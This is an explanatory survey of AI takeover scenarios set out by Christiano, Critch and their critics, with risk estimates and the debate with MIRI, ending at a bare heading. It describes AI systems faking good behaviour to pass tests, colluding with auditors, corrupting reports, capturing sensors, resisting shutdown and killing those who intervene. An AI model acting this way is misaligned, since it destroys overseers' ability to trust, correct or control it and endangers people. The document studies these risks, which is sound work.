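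Eventually the city has so many systems and targets that no official can work out why the figures have changed. So the city buys another AI to look for manipulation. It has to score that AI too, perhaps by how many of its findings officials accept, which rewards findings that sound convincing. Christiano expects that fixing these problems will itself come to rely on trial and error, with its own easily measured objective.

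By the time a mayor tries to scrap the arrangement, reported crime is at a record low and most residents say they feel safe. The systems that run election campaigns and news sites have their own targets, and some of them score better if the reform fails, so they can work against it without conspiring. Christiano expects large attempts at reform to face opposition from millions of such systems, each pursuing a simple goal.

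In this story, people do notice faults in weaker systems and respond to them, as Barnett and other optimists expect, but their repairs fix only what they can see.

### No clear moment when control is lost

Christiano thought people might never all agree that things had gone wrong. Much of the public would vaguely sense that they had and might support populist reforms, but these would be poorly aimed. Some countries might slow down sharply, but they would then fall behind economically and militarily.

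Experts would also have good reasons to disagree. People really would be getting richer for a while, and in the short term the loss of control would look much like familiar problems such as corporate lobbying. People could reasonably argue about whether AI systems' goals were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Christiano called this outcome "going out with a whimper" because humans gradually lose any real ability to influence where society is heading.

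The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether Christiano's scenario was a future catastrophe or just a description of current events. Its resemblance to the present makes the mechanism more believable, because institutions already chase bad measures, but it also makes the outcome look less catastrophic, because societies have survived a lot of this behavior. Christiano's prediction depends on AI making the problem much worse while human reasoning becomes too weak to correct it.

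Rohin Shah somewhat expected people to solve this problem by default, because they could use more capable AI to improve human reasoning. The researcher Carl Shulman thought the in-between state that Christiano described was unstable, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage, while people who could no longer undo it would go on to lose nearly all control.

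Another commenter, SoerenMind, replied that somewhat aligned systems might aim at the wrong thing when asked to solve alignment. The plan would most plausibly work if people could check the answers, but then supervising AI would be fairly easy anyway. The systems might produce solutions that only look right to researchers, just as the systems in the crime example might reduce only the crimes that victims report.

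Bad measures alone may not make the damage permanent, because a badly run society might recover once enough people understood what had happened. In a later clarification that a commenter copied under the post, Christiano said he counted the catastrophic versions of Part I as a kind of misaligned power-seeking, and that power-seeking was the main way the problem would become permanent. Part II explains why some AI systems might prevent a recovery.

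### How training can favour influence-seeking systems

Organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth tend to expand their own influence. Unless competitors or a deliberate effort hold them back, they can come to dominate the system they are part of. Christiano worried that training could accidentally produce AI systems of this kind.

Training tries out a vast number of policies, which are ways of deciding what to do, and refines the ones that perform well. A policy that understands the world well and seeks influence would perform well in training, because developers deploy systems that perform well, and a deployed system can gain influence. A policy that only aims to do its job would also perform well, so developers can't distinguish the two by their training scores alone.

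One commenter thought this sounded circular. Christiano replied with the example of a competent policy that wants paperclips in the very long run. It could work out that performing well in training would help it get paperclips later, and do so for that reason. Training would then select it, even though nobody had rewarded it for wanting paperclips or influence.

Another commenter, John Maxwell, objected by citing a real AI system that played a boat-racing game. The system's reward was slightly wrong, and it collected power-ups instead of finishing the race. Maxwell argued that if performing well was the best way to gain influence, the boat should have finished the race to fool its developers. Christiano answered that he worried mainly about influence-seeking that emerges inside a system because training selects for it, and less about an AI that seeks influence to achieve a goal such as collecting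 power-ups. The boat is therefore weak evidence against his view, although it shows that systems with bad goals sometimes reveal them.

Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. One reason for concern is that many different goals could lead a system to seek influence, while the goal its developers intended is a much narrower target. One reason for reassurance is that training changes successful policies gradually, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. But if its understanding of the goal was still imperfect by then, a slight increase in influence-seeking could improve its score as much as a better understanding would.

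He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it. The researcher Jan Kulveit suggested that influence-seeking might take more computation than simply doing the task, in which case developers could partly suppress it by rewarding efficiency. *What failure looks like* contains no experiment that could settle how common the problem would be.

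#### Why testing for good behaviour can backfire

Influence-seeking systems may be very hard to get rid of once they exist. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. Christiano warned that careless testing could even make things worse.

For example, suppose a company has 90 straightforward systems and 10 influence-seeking ones. It runs a test that wrongly fails 20 percent of the straightforward systems because they make clumsy mistakes, while the influence-seekers study the test and all pass. The company keeps 72 straightforward systems and all 10 influence-seekers, whose share rises from 10 percent to about 12. After five rounds, it is about 25 percent. These numbers are invented, and a test that caught even half of the influence-seekers in each round would reduce their share. The outcome depends on whether the testers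 can see something that the systems can't fake.

Christiano called efforts to suppress influence-seeking "immune systems" and argued that they work only if the people or machines running them understand more than the systems they are trying to catch. If AI becomes more sophisticated than humans, people will have to automate much of this work. But training could produce influence-seekers among the AI monitors too, including the older AI systems that Barnett would rely on.

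Spreading the work across many machines would not necessarily help. Christiano thought the same selection could happen inside a single computer or across a whole economy, including one in which engineers improve an automated company by trial and error. Once influence-seekers exist, a complicated economy gives them more ways to expand. He did think it might help to avoid training a whole system for a single final result, because people would then better understand how it reasons.

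### How a gradual story ends in a sudden break

Influence-seeking systems first gain influence by being useful and looking harmless. They earn money for their owners, give sensible policy advice so that people ask them for more, and try to make people happy.

Occasionally, one of these automated systems fails badly. An automated company might run off with the money. A law enforcement system might seize resources and defend itself when people discover its bad behaviour and try to shut it down. Christiano expected people to understand the general danger but struggle to estimate its size, and he thought prevention might be expensive.

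While people can still recover from a failure, an influence-seeking system has good reason to behave, because people will shut it down if it doesn't. But as people hand over more of the economy and the government to automated systems, they eventually reach a point where they could not recover if many of those systems failed together. An influence-seeking system may then gain more from the aftermath of a catastrophe than from continuing to cooperate, even though its goals haven't changed and it may be no more capable than before.

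Christiano expected the catastrophe to come when society was already vulnerable, such as during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. In his scenario, this shock pushes a few automated systems into conditions unlike those in their training, and they fail. Their failures make the shock worse, so more systems fail. Frightened people make mistakes too, and the incentives that normally keep institutions working break down.

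Some of these systems fail because they can't handle unfamiliar conditions, and others because they no longer have an incentive to behave well. Christiano called this "going out with a bang", and it might look like an ordinary accident or a war. People can rebuild after an ordinary accident, but here the influence-seeking systems remain and are probably too sophisticated to remove.

The break could also happen without any visible disaster. As governments automate their police forces, bureaucracies and armies, their leaders depend on machinery they don't fully understand. One day a general might give an order and find that nobody carries it out. The government would panic and try to respond, but that might run into the same problem.

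The blogger Zack Davis described Part II as the classic treacherous turn, but spread across many systems in society instead of a single superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, also thought Part II closely matched Bostrom's story. Part II reaches its turn without the jump in AI abilities that Bostrom's version depends on, because the sudden change is in the systems' behaviour.

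#### Would the systems turn at the same time?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, doubted that they would. He argued that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should have an incentive to police each other and prevent one. He compared them to world leaders. The world might not recover if every leader launched a coup at once, but that doesn't make it likely, because they would need some strong way to coordinate.

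Wei Dai replied that rebellions can spread without much coordination. In China's Warlord Era, many military commanders became warlords during the same breakdown. Dai thought most of today's leaders don't launch coups because they would gain little beyond the power they already have. AI systems might have more to gain, especially if they expected humans to take back control later.

Ngo answered that coordination seemed difficult if each system had about as much power as a company does now, but fairly easy if each had as much as a country. Another commenter, niplav, pointed out that each system might have an incentive to turn against humans early to get ahead of the others, which would increase the chance that humans noticed and responded.

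These objections make Part II less likely, but they don't rule it out. The initial shock could help AI systems coordinate, because many would see it at once and each could conclude that it was time to turn against humans. Whether enough of them did would depend on how much power they had and how many systems were still on the humans' side.

Ngo returned to the post about a year later, found it too vague, and lowered his confidence in the scenario. The post did not explain which shocks people could recover from, whether AI would need to control armies, or how well the systems would have to cooperate. Shah also thought the post had little detail, but still considered Part II a good abstract description of what he was trying to prevent. Christiano had acknowledged in the post that any precise vision of a catastrophe was very unlikely to come true.

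### How readers missed the takeover

Part II ends with AI systems in control and humans unable to remove them, but some readers got a much milder impression. Dylan Matthews wrote about the post for Vox in 2019, and Shulman copied passages from his article into the comments. In those passages, Matthews wrote that Christiano's first scenario "doesn't precisely envision human extinction" and described it as one of human irrelevance. He described the machines in the second scenario as still persuasive after the breakdown and still giving advice that some people would follow.

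Shulman blamed Christiano's wording, which he thought systematically misled readers into believing that no robot armies would seize control of the world. He argued that by that stage any army worth having would be robotic, so a conflict with AI would mean facing military force that humans could not overcome.

Shulman also thought the Vox article used the wrong sense of "influence". It described influence-seeking as persuading people, as when a startup wins over investors. Shulman understood it as a tendency to grow in power and numbers, including by fighting humans when doing so is advantageous.

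Christiano agreed that the article had made this mistake and said he should probably change the word "influence", which he had meant to include control of the military. He also thought the article had described Part I better than Part II, which "really is more like Terminator".

At first, he defended leaving out the robot armies. He expected humans to lose before AI was strong enough to defeat a united humanity in open war, because there would be easier ways for things to go wrong. Emphasising an army might make people think that unity and stability would solve the problem, when they would only delay it. Shulman accepted that AI could win in other ways, but said that all of them end with AI controlling the means of force, and that stating this helps people understand where the story leads.

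Christiano then agreed that "there was a miscommunication about the end state". He said his phrase for the result of Part II, "lots of obvious destruction", was an understatement. He still stood by the example of a military order that nobody obeys.

#### How long the gradual part might last

Christiano also called Part I misleading, because the period it describes might be brief. He expected AI capable of causing a catastrophe to arrive only shortly before the "singularity", a period of extremely fast technological change. If there is a Dyson sphere (a vast structure that collects a star's energy) in 2050, he wrote, it's not clear that anyone cares what happened in 2048 and 2049. He thought the last sentence of Part I was the most misleading. It imagines human values as one force among many by the time humanity spreads through the stars, which can easily give the impression that the decline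 would take centuries.

He had focused on this period because he thought it contained the last chances to prevent disaster. By the time robot armies were killing people, it would be far too late. He also worried that imagining killer robots leads people to underestimate how hard alignment is, because it makes the problem sound like just giving AI a goal that rules out killing.

He thought that if specifying goals were the only problem, developers could probably build AI that really did avoid killing people. They might train it to choose actions that it predicts will lead to videos people find acceptable. The videos could still look fine after humans had lost control, because seeing the problem would require understanding facts too complicated for any human.

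Shulman pointed out that Christiano had written elsewhere about AI tampering with the cameras to produce good videos. Christiano replied that most plausible ways of tampering would leave hints along the way that a weaker AI could recognise. He expected this defence to break down eventually, but quite late. He agreed that a robot takeover would follow soon after the events in Part I, perhaps within about a year.

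Christiano's optimism about alignment is another reason Part I is mild. He thought alignment would most likely succeed, so the failures he found most realistic were near misses, in which people had solved enough of the problem to avoid the most obvious disasters for a while. Someone who expects alignment to fail completely would imagine something worse from the start. But a failure that looks mild can still end in takeover, and in 2023 Fortune reported that a "full-blown A.I. takeover scenario" was top of mind for Christiano.

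Other writers disagree about how much physical force matters. The blogger skluug argued that people who worry about AI risk should stop distancing themselves from the *Terminator* films because, apart from the time travel, they are worried about an AI like the films' Skynet. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, questioned whether the story needed robot armies. She could easily imagine AI taking over mostly by persuasion and manipulation, and eliminating humans only as an afterthought, once it had machines to do their physical work. If there was any fighting, it might be mostly between humans.

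## How Christiano varied speed, alignment difficulty and institutional response

In April 2021, two years after "What failure looks like", Christiano posted a more detailed story of failure, "Another (outer) alignment failure story", and explained which of its assumptions differed from what he expected. The researcher Andrew Critch had published a similar story shortly before. In Christiano's story, institutions respond better than he thought they would, and people still lose control within a few years.

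The word "outer" in the title refers to a common division of the alignment problem into two parts. Outer alignment means choosing a training objective that captures what people want, and inner alignment means getting the trained system to pursue that objective. Inner alignment is surprisingly easy in this story. The AI systems pursue what their training rewarded, which is outcomes that look good to the people judging them, and none of them is secretly waiting for a chance to gain influence.

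### From an economic boom to captured sensors

The story begins with a boom in which AI systems run factories, warehouses and building sites, and choose investments using forecasts and audits that other AI systems produce. People can still follow what is happening, and many are getting rich. American defence officials have no idea what a war would now look like, but their priority is to keep the boom going as fast as China's, because falling even a few years behind might make the United States irrelevant.

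Soon people can no longer tell whether a factory design is good or why an investment makes sense, so they start judging AI systems by results. Shareholders get their money, customers like the products, and American cities stay safe in simulated wars.

Some failures happen along the way. One financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report excellent results with no revenue behind them. In a war game, the drones defending a city let the enemy take it, but corrupt the outgoing communications so that everything seems fine.

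None of these problems is hard to fix. Developers penalise the adviser if anyone discovers the fraud, use corrected audits, and check on the city by satellite. The systems learn that the report must look good today and that nothing can look suspicious next year.

People keep adding checks. They audit the auditors and put cameras in their offices in case someone threatens them. If an attacker tampers with the link to one camera, a hundred others can see it. But the world is also becoming harder to understand. Factories mostly make parts for other factories, chief executives get their talking points from AI assistants, and the generals no longer understand their own army.

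At this stage people could still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would give up its military power, and its AI systems can forecast well what would happen next. Life is also improving as people get beautiful new homes and great products, and it is hard to say what the harm is.

Drones then become able to steal, kidnap and extort without being traced to an owner. Governments solve this with new regulations and many more cameras. Nobody really understands how the regulations work, but people trust them because the attacks stop. They trust international treaties for the same reason.

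Warnings gradually stop being useful. At first, watchdog systems explain dangers that people can understand and act on. But a system trained to find frightening stories will always find some, and eventually nobody can tell which are real. When people investigate a factory, ordinary AI auditors report that nothing is wrong, while more sceptical ones always report a problem they can't demonstrate. Inspectors who take the factory apart find huge numbers of robots and components, and can't work out what they are for.

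Finally, the AI systems capture the sensors. They insert security flaws, destroy equipment too quickly for anyone to notice, and replace the data used for training with endless good news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. The systems now score perfectly on the measures they were trained on, and humans are dead or powerless. Christiano told a reader that the systems would most likely kill people incidentally while seizing the sensors, or else set aside a tiny share of their resources to keep people alive and happy.

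Christiano imagined the AI systems competing constantly, mostly in mundane ways, as when marketing systems for McDonald's and Burger King fight over customers. A reader asked why an inspector AI would not earn a large reward by exposing the plan. Christiano replied that developers would already have trained some systems to explain risks, so any plan that people could understand would have come to light. A plan could therefore succeed only if it did not look clearly bad even after other AI systems had pointed out every catch. For example, it might depend on computer systems interacting in ways that no human can follow.

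Christiano called this one of the big ways the story was more pessimistic than his default view. The ending therefore depends on a strong assumption about the limits of human understanding, which the story illustrates without establishing.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Christiano wrote a story in which alignment is somewhat harder, society more competent, and the outcome worse than he expected. He guessed that the story was at about the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these, which makes each one unlikely but not outlandish.

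Christiano chose the story's speed separately from its alignment difficulty and institutional response. The story takes about three years to go from a "kind of weird" world to the singularity. His own guess was 3 to 30 years, depending largely on what counts as "weird", so three years felt a bit fast to him.

Christiano thought the story would be much scarier with a much faster takeoff and significantly less scary with a much slower one, mainly because people would have more time to solve the problems. But he was comparing longer and shorter takeoffs, and the three-year version is already gradual, with no single project leaping ahead of all the others.

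Christiano also thought speed would depend partly on regulation and on whether competition between the United States and China led both to adopt AI very quickly. Institutions can therefore affect how much time people have as well as how well they use it.

Christiano's story assumes a competent society and easy inner alignment, so one reader was surprised that its outcome was worse than he expected in reality. Christiano answered that he expected people to have a long time to work on these problems and to make much more progress than they do in the story. He meant "subjective" time, which measures how much thinking gets done. If AI systems are doing much of the research, work that would once have taken decades could be done in a few calendar years.

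In the story, powerful AI assistants do provide this kind of help and put a huge amount of work into alignment, but the work fails. Christiano thought there was a reasonable chance that "alignment just isn't very tractable", in which case events could go this way.

#### A less competent society

Christiano doubted that society would be as competent and unified as in the story. He could also imagine things becoming a complete mess much earlier, with AI systems committing fraud and stealing from people everywhere while the means of correcting them broke down.

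In *AMA*, a question session that began at the end of the same month, Christiano gave his best guess about what would have happened if AI did drive humanity extinct. He described a version of the same story with weaker institutions, in which developers don't follow best practices and the AI systems' long-term predictions fail to reflect the chance of a general collapse. The world gradually goes wrong while everyone yells about it, without any dramatic capture of the sensors.

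In this version, watchdogs can give fairly good arguments about what is wrong. Institutions fix the obvious problems but fail to respond intelligently to those that are only fairly obvious.

If society is less competent, catastrophe doesn't require alignment to be as hard as it is in the original story. A competent society solves every problem that people can understand, so only problems they can't understand can destroy it. A less competent society can also be destroyed by problems that its own experts have correctly explained. AI progress is gradual in both cases.

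Better institutions might also have saved the people in the original story. A reader suggested that AI negotiators could broker an international agreement to stop development until people understood AI better. Christiano said this was feasible and might be the easiest way to avoid the failure, although he did not work on it.

### What his probabilities measure

Christiano has given several numbers for the risk from AI, and they don't all measure the same thing. In August 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he guessed that failing to align AI made the future about 10 percent worse in expectation, counting only failures of intent alignment. He said he had made the number up, but thought the real figure was less than 50 percent, and more than 10 percent if AI arrived soon.

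In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Christiano put the expected loss of the future's value at 10 to 20 percent. Expected loss combines how likely a failure is with how bad it would be. A 20 percent chance of losing half the value of the future and a 10 percent chance of losing all of it are both expected losses of 10 percent. Christiano said the loss would be close to 100 percent if people definitely got alignment as wrong as possible, but not quite 100 because he thought the result would probably still be better than a barren Earth.

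In spring 2023, Christiano said on a podcast that there was maybe "a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reached human level, Fortune reported. Some people misinterpreted the numbers he had quoted, so he published a breakdown. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* (Young, 2023) collects diagrams that show the breakdown as branching paths.

| Year | Christiano's estimate | What it measures |
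|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 10% | Expected loss of the future's value from failing to align AI |
| 2021 | 10–20% | The same |
| 2023 | 22% | AI takeover |
| 2023 | 20% | Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI |
| 2023 | 46% | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within 10 years of powerful AI |

He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete. The 22 percent is the sum of a 15 percent chance that AI systems built by humans take over and a 7 percent chance that those systems don't, but a smarter AI they build, or a later AI in that chain, does.

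The 46 percent includes the 22 percent. Another 9 points come from most humans dying in some other way, such as a more destructive war or terrorism. The remaining 15 come from other permanent mistakes during a period of very rapid change, such as people driving themselves crazy, creating a dystopia or making unwise commitments. Christiano did not regard all of this as harm "from AI".

Christiano's 2023 estimate of 46 percent covers far more kinds of failure than his 2019 estimate of 10 percent, so comparing the two does not show that his estimate rose. The 46 percent is also not an estimate of extinction, since he thought many takeovers would leave most people alive. He put the chance that most humans die because of a takeover at 11 percent.

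All these numbers are very rough. Christiano asked readers to treat the 2023 percentages as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 50 percent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after. Only the 15 percent estimate was closely related to his job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that.

The estimates also assume that people will try to prevent a disaster. When a commenter asked about a world without such efforts, Christiano changed only that assumption and put the chance that human-built AI would take over at about 50 percent instead of 15. He doubted that "no effort" had a clear meaning, partly because it's hard to separate voluntary measures from government regulation.

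### Why he was more hopeful than MIRI

Christiano's 2019 estimate was well below those of researchers at MIRI, where Yudkowsky works. He explained his relative optimism to AI Impacts in terms of "saving throws". In tabletop games, a saving throw is a roll of the dice that gives a character a chance to escape harm. He thought humanity had several:

- There may be no serious alignment problem.
- If there is one, people may cope with it just by trying.
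- If that would be hard, researchers may solve the problem on paper in advance.
- If nobody solves it, people may choose not to build AI that destroys everything they value.
- If they build it anyway, unaligned AI may turn out not to be that bad.

Christiano put the odds that a real problem existed at about two to one, and gave researchers at least a one-in-three chance of solving it on paper. Suppose, for illustration, that people also have a 50 percent chance of coping by trial and error and a 50 percent chance of refusing to build dangerous AI. If these chances are independent, the probability that the problem exists and all three responses fail is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or about 11 percent. Someone can therefore think each step is quite likely to go wrong and still end up near his estimate.

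These chances are not independent. Christiano pointed out that an incompetent society is more likely to fail both at solving the problem and at agreeing not to destroy the world. But some theoretical understanding, a somewhat easier problem and a moderately careful society might together be enough, even if none of them would be enough alone. He said that the last saving throw, that unaligned AI might not be so bad, contributed little to reducing the risk.

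Takeoff speed matters most for whether people can cope by trial and error, because that takes time. It has much less to do with whether an alignment problem exists or whether unaligned AI would be bad. Even a slow takeoff would not help much if the problem had no solution and people insisted on building AI anyway.

#### How hard a problem looks before anyone has solved it

Much of Christiano's disagreement with MIRI was about how to reason when nobody knows the answer. He started from the idea that few things can reduce the value of the future by 10 percent, since a hundred of them, each removing a tenth of what was left, would leave only about 0.003 percent. He also thought that people building AI would usually try to make it do what they wanted. For both reasons, he needed a strong argument to believe the risk was high, and he didn't think the existing arguments were strong enough.

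One such argument is that only a tiny fraction of possible AI systems would have the right goals. Christiano replied that only a tiny fraction of possible computer programs can do your taxes, and people still find one that can. We can learn little from how small the fraction is unless we also know how well developers can find the systems they want.

In Christiano's experience, many randomly generated algorithm problems are impossible, and many of the rest take a year of work, or ten. Few are possible but enormously hard. So he was not very discouraged by early failures to solve alignment. He admitted that messier problems can take a lot of effort even when possible, and alignment may well be messy.

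MIRI's researchers often compared training an AI to evolution, which selected humans for having children but produced people with many other goals. Christiano preferred the comparison to animal breeding. He thought he might be able to breed a docile, friendly animal modestly smarter than humans, which could then help him breed a slightly smarter one. MIRI's researchers doubted that such a creature would stay friendly through radical changes in its intelligence or situation.

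This hope depends on gradual progress, because each generation has to understand the next well enough to help. But it also depends on each generation being friendly, and small steps don't guarantee that. A fault that gets slightly worse with each generation could eventually become serious, and Christiano suspected that MIRI had something like this in mind.

Christiano and MIRI also had different standards for success. As Christiano understood it, MIRI wanted to guarantee that nobody, including future AI systems, would ever create an unaligned intelligence. He wanted to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as humans were in, and let them handle later problems. Part of the difference in their estimates therefore comes from which problems each side thinks it has to solve. His 2023 breakdown shows this by listing the 7 percent chance of a later takeover separately.

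#### Confidence in institutions can fall on its own

Christiano also expected people to become more worried if the danger was real. Developers don't want to build AI that destroys everything, and good evidence would give them a reason to stop. He said he would become almost as pessimistic as MIRI if alignment was impossibly hard and the evidence for this would never improve.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano wrote that in 2019 he had been 50-50 on whether humanity would rise to a new challenge with very high stakes, and that COVID had lowered his confidence further. He also called it wishful thinking to respond to a story of doom by saying that people would never let it happen.

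This was a change only in his view of institutions, since a pandemic is very little evidence about how smoothly AI will improve. He still thought Yudkowsky was probably wrong to expect sharp jumps in capability. In 2019 he had told AI Impacts that his optimism could also change if AI systems became deceptive despite simple oversight, or depending on how much progress researchers made on alignment. Either could happen in a gradual takeoff.

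### How much risk must be in gradual worlds

Christiano's numbers might come mainly from his doubts about gradual takeoff, if he thought fast takeoffs were disastrous and gradual ones were fairly safe. In *AMA* he gave a probability of maybe 25 percent that takeoff would be fast by his world output test. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reported in 2022 that he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

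We can check how far this could be true by assuming that every fast takeoff ends in irreversible failure. Fast takeoffs would then contribute 33 percentage points to his total of 46. The other 13 would have to come from the 67 percent of worlds where takeoff is gradual:

(0.46 − 0.33) / 0.67 ≈ 0.19

So even on this extreme assumption, at least 19 percent of gradual takeoffs go irreversibly wrong. If only 70 percent of fast takeoffs fail, the figure for gradual ones rises to 34 percent.

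The same method gives no minimum for the risk of AI takeover in gradual worlds, because takeover in about two-thirds of fast worlds and no gradual ones would account for the whole 22 percent. Christiano's numbers imply a substantial risk of *some* permanent failure in gradual worlds, but that failure could be a dystopia or a war instead of a takeover.

The result also depends on which estimate of takeoff speed we use. The one-in-three figure was reported a year before Christiano gave the 46 percent, and he gave higher and lower numbers at other times. In his reply about AI and world output, he went as high as 40 to 50 percent.

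However, a world can fail the output test without any jump in AI abilities. In a separate discussion of Yudkowsky's forecasts, Christiano put only 10 to 20 percent on the crazier kind of takeoff that Yudkowsky imagines, compared with about 30 percent on failing the output test. The lower range is arguably better for judging whether progress without a jump would be safe.

| Chance of the fast worlds we set aside | Minimum irreversible failure in the rest | Minimum AI takeover in the rest |
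|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 13% |
| 20% | 33% | 3% |
| 25% | 28% | none |
| 33% | 19% | none |
| 40% | 10% | none |
| 50% | none | none |

Using the lower range gives a minimum of 3 percent for takeover, but the numbers are too rough for the difference between 3 percent and zero to mean much. Christiano's statements about takeover are better evidence of whether he expected it in gradual worlds.

#### Takeover without a jump

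Christiano's best guess about how AI would cause extinction is a gradual scenario, the version of the 2021 story with weaker institutions. He described much the same scenario to Filan, in which humans would by default have less and less idea of what was going on. He compared them to a rich person who gives subordinates instructions, finds that nothing ever seems to happen, and can't work out whom to hold accountable.

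He expected this to follow from handing over nearly all important thinking to machines. One bad employee is manageable, but he asked listeners to imagine ten for every human. People might be unable to take the work back because nothing else could do it as efficiently. By the time people realised how badly things were going, the AI systems might also control whatever was needed to replace them. He thought AI would by default be running most of the militaries that mattered, so people who resisted could face violent conflict.

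Christiano guessed that one to five years would pass between AI doubling human productivity and AI making humans obsolete, and he thought Yudkowsky might say one month. In 2022 he wrote that AI would probably go from having a large impact to transforming the world beyond recognition in years rather than decades, with a real chance of months, and that this speed made alignment harder.

In the same 2022 reply, Christiano rejected Yudkowsky's argument for sharp capability gains but agreed that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. He also thought there was a good chance that this would look like an abrupt coup. When a commenter questioned his forecast of smooth progress, he explained that he was forecasting how well AI systems would perform, and was not predicting that AI would be safe or that the risk would emerge gradually.

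## Loss of control through competition among many AI systems

In Christiano's stories, people lose control because their AI systems pursue goals nobody wanted them to have. Andrew Critch thinks people could also lose control while each system does roughly what its owner wants, because competing owners would each hand over a little more control to keep up with the rest.

Critch (2021) tells several stories of this kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. "Multipolar" means that the world has many powerful actors rather than a single dominant one.

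### The production web

The main story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language with planning. Technology companies use it to build software that advises managers, and managers soon let the software run their staff directly. Companies that don't automate their decisions fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry.

The most automated companies negotiate fastest, so they do more and more business with each other. Some supply materials, buildings and electricity, and others use robots to make almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that no longer needs any outside company. Within a few years, software and robots replace most of their human workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

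Life is good at first because goods are very cheap. But the companies find human banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. The courts can't help, because antitrust law is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the factories for their basic needs and can't overcome the factories' defences. The companies gradually use up or destroy things humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans can no longer survive.

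Critch then retells the story several times, changing who does what, and humanity dies out in every version. In one version, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, the banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies are doing. Some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then have to relax their own rules or lose importance. In a much faster version, trading programs are giving away houses within a year.

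Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process". His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. Competitive pressure keeps the production web going in the same way, because if one company refuses to automate, a rival takes its place.

Aligning or shutting down a single AI system might therefore not be enough. Critch wants AI systems to have strong preferences against pushing humans aside, but he also wants to reduce the competitive pressure and help companies and countries cooperate more. He thinks such a process can arise at any takeoff speed. A slower takeoff does give people more chances to step in, and he accepts that a slow war might be less likely to kill everyone than a very fast one.

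### Whether the story needs misaligned AI

Christiano objected in the comments that the machines in the story are misaligned in the ordinary sense. Shareholders want money so that they can spend it on things they care about, so he asked why a company whose AI served them would end up producing things that were no use to them. He argued that an aligned automated chief executive would tell the board what was likely to happen. If food and oxygen were running out, it would work as hard to secure them as it did to secure electricity.

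Critch answered that the board would already have told the AI to stop checking in. The AI and the board meet regularly at first, but the meetings slow the company down, so the board cuts them back. The AI may even warn that it will make more decisions the board dislikes. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting back on meetings, but they never reach a deal. Critch also treats alignment as a matter of degree and worries about small imperfections adding up. 0.9999 is very close to 1, but multiplied by itself a million times, it is practically zero.

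Christiano thought a central example of misalignment was an AI that keeps its board happy while drifting away from what the board really wants. He thought intent alignment would prevent this catastrophe, but not every AI catastrophe.

Some of this is a disagreement about what to call "aligned". The rest is about how much influence people would lose by insisting on human values, which Christiano thought was very little. He imagined someone who saves 95 percent of their income in a world where the average is 99 percent. By the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, he reckoned, this person's share of it would have fallen by about half. It falls by even less in a simple model where wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income saved:

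10,000^(0.95/0.99) ≈ 6,900

The person becomes 6,900 times richer and keeps about 69 percent of their original share, despite spending five times as much of their income as everyone else.

If keeping humans involved in decisions halved a company's growth rate, the company would grow only 100-fold while the economy grew 10,000-fold, and its share of the economy would fall to 1 percent of what it had been. Christiano was thinking mainly of the resources needed to look after people, and Critch of the delay from consulting them. That delay could slow growth far more than looking after people would, once machines work much faster than humans. Christiano would answer that an aligned AI can act quickly for its owners without asking them about everything, and will give their property back when they want it.

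Critch also argued that the parts of each society devoted to production would get very good at cooperating with each other and eventually overwhelm the societies they came from. Christiano asked for an example. He argued that American and Chinese manufacturers who shared their discoveries freely would lose out to manufacturers who charged for theirs, so he didn't see why manufacturers would cooperate better than their governments. Critch suggested that highly automated companies might be better at striking deals, but he gave no detailed case, and this remains one of the weaker parts of his argument.

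#### Whether owners would be warned in time

Carl Shulman agreed with Christiano and added an argument about governments. The United States, its allies and China control a large part of the world economy, and they regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. Even roughly honest AI advisers would tell these countries' leaders that they were about to die along with everyone else. Only a handful of governments would have to agree, and they could slow down and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. He compared their motive to the wish to avoid nuclear war, which is much stronger than the wish to time climate policy well.

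Vanessa Kosoy thought aligned AI systems could also help solve the bargaining problem, since people could ask them to design AI that cooperates better.

Another commenter doubted that the advice would be good enough. A government might wrongly assume that an AI that excelled in many areas was also good at military bargaining. The AI could then sincerely recommend threatening automatic retaliation, the other side's AI could do the same, and this could lead to a war that nobody wanted. Shulman replied that an AI powerful enough for governments to hand it such decisions should be able to forecast the danger.

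Critch was not persuaded that governments would prevent a loss of control. He estimated at least a 10 percent chance that, this century, two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out. He estimated at most about a 3 percent chance that a single system would take over the world.

Honest advisers would make it much harder for humanity to drift into extinction without noticing. They would help less if everyone could see the danger but each government expected the others to cheat. Shulman thought it possible, though unlikely, that the United States and China would wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with aligned advisers.

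### Why institutions might stop serving people

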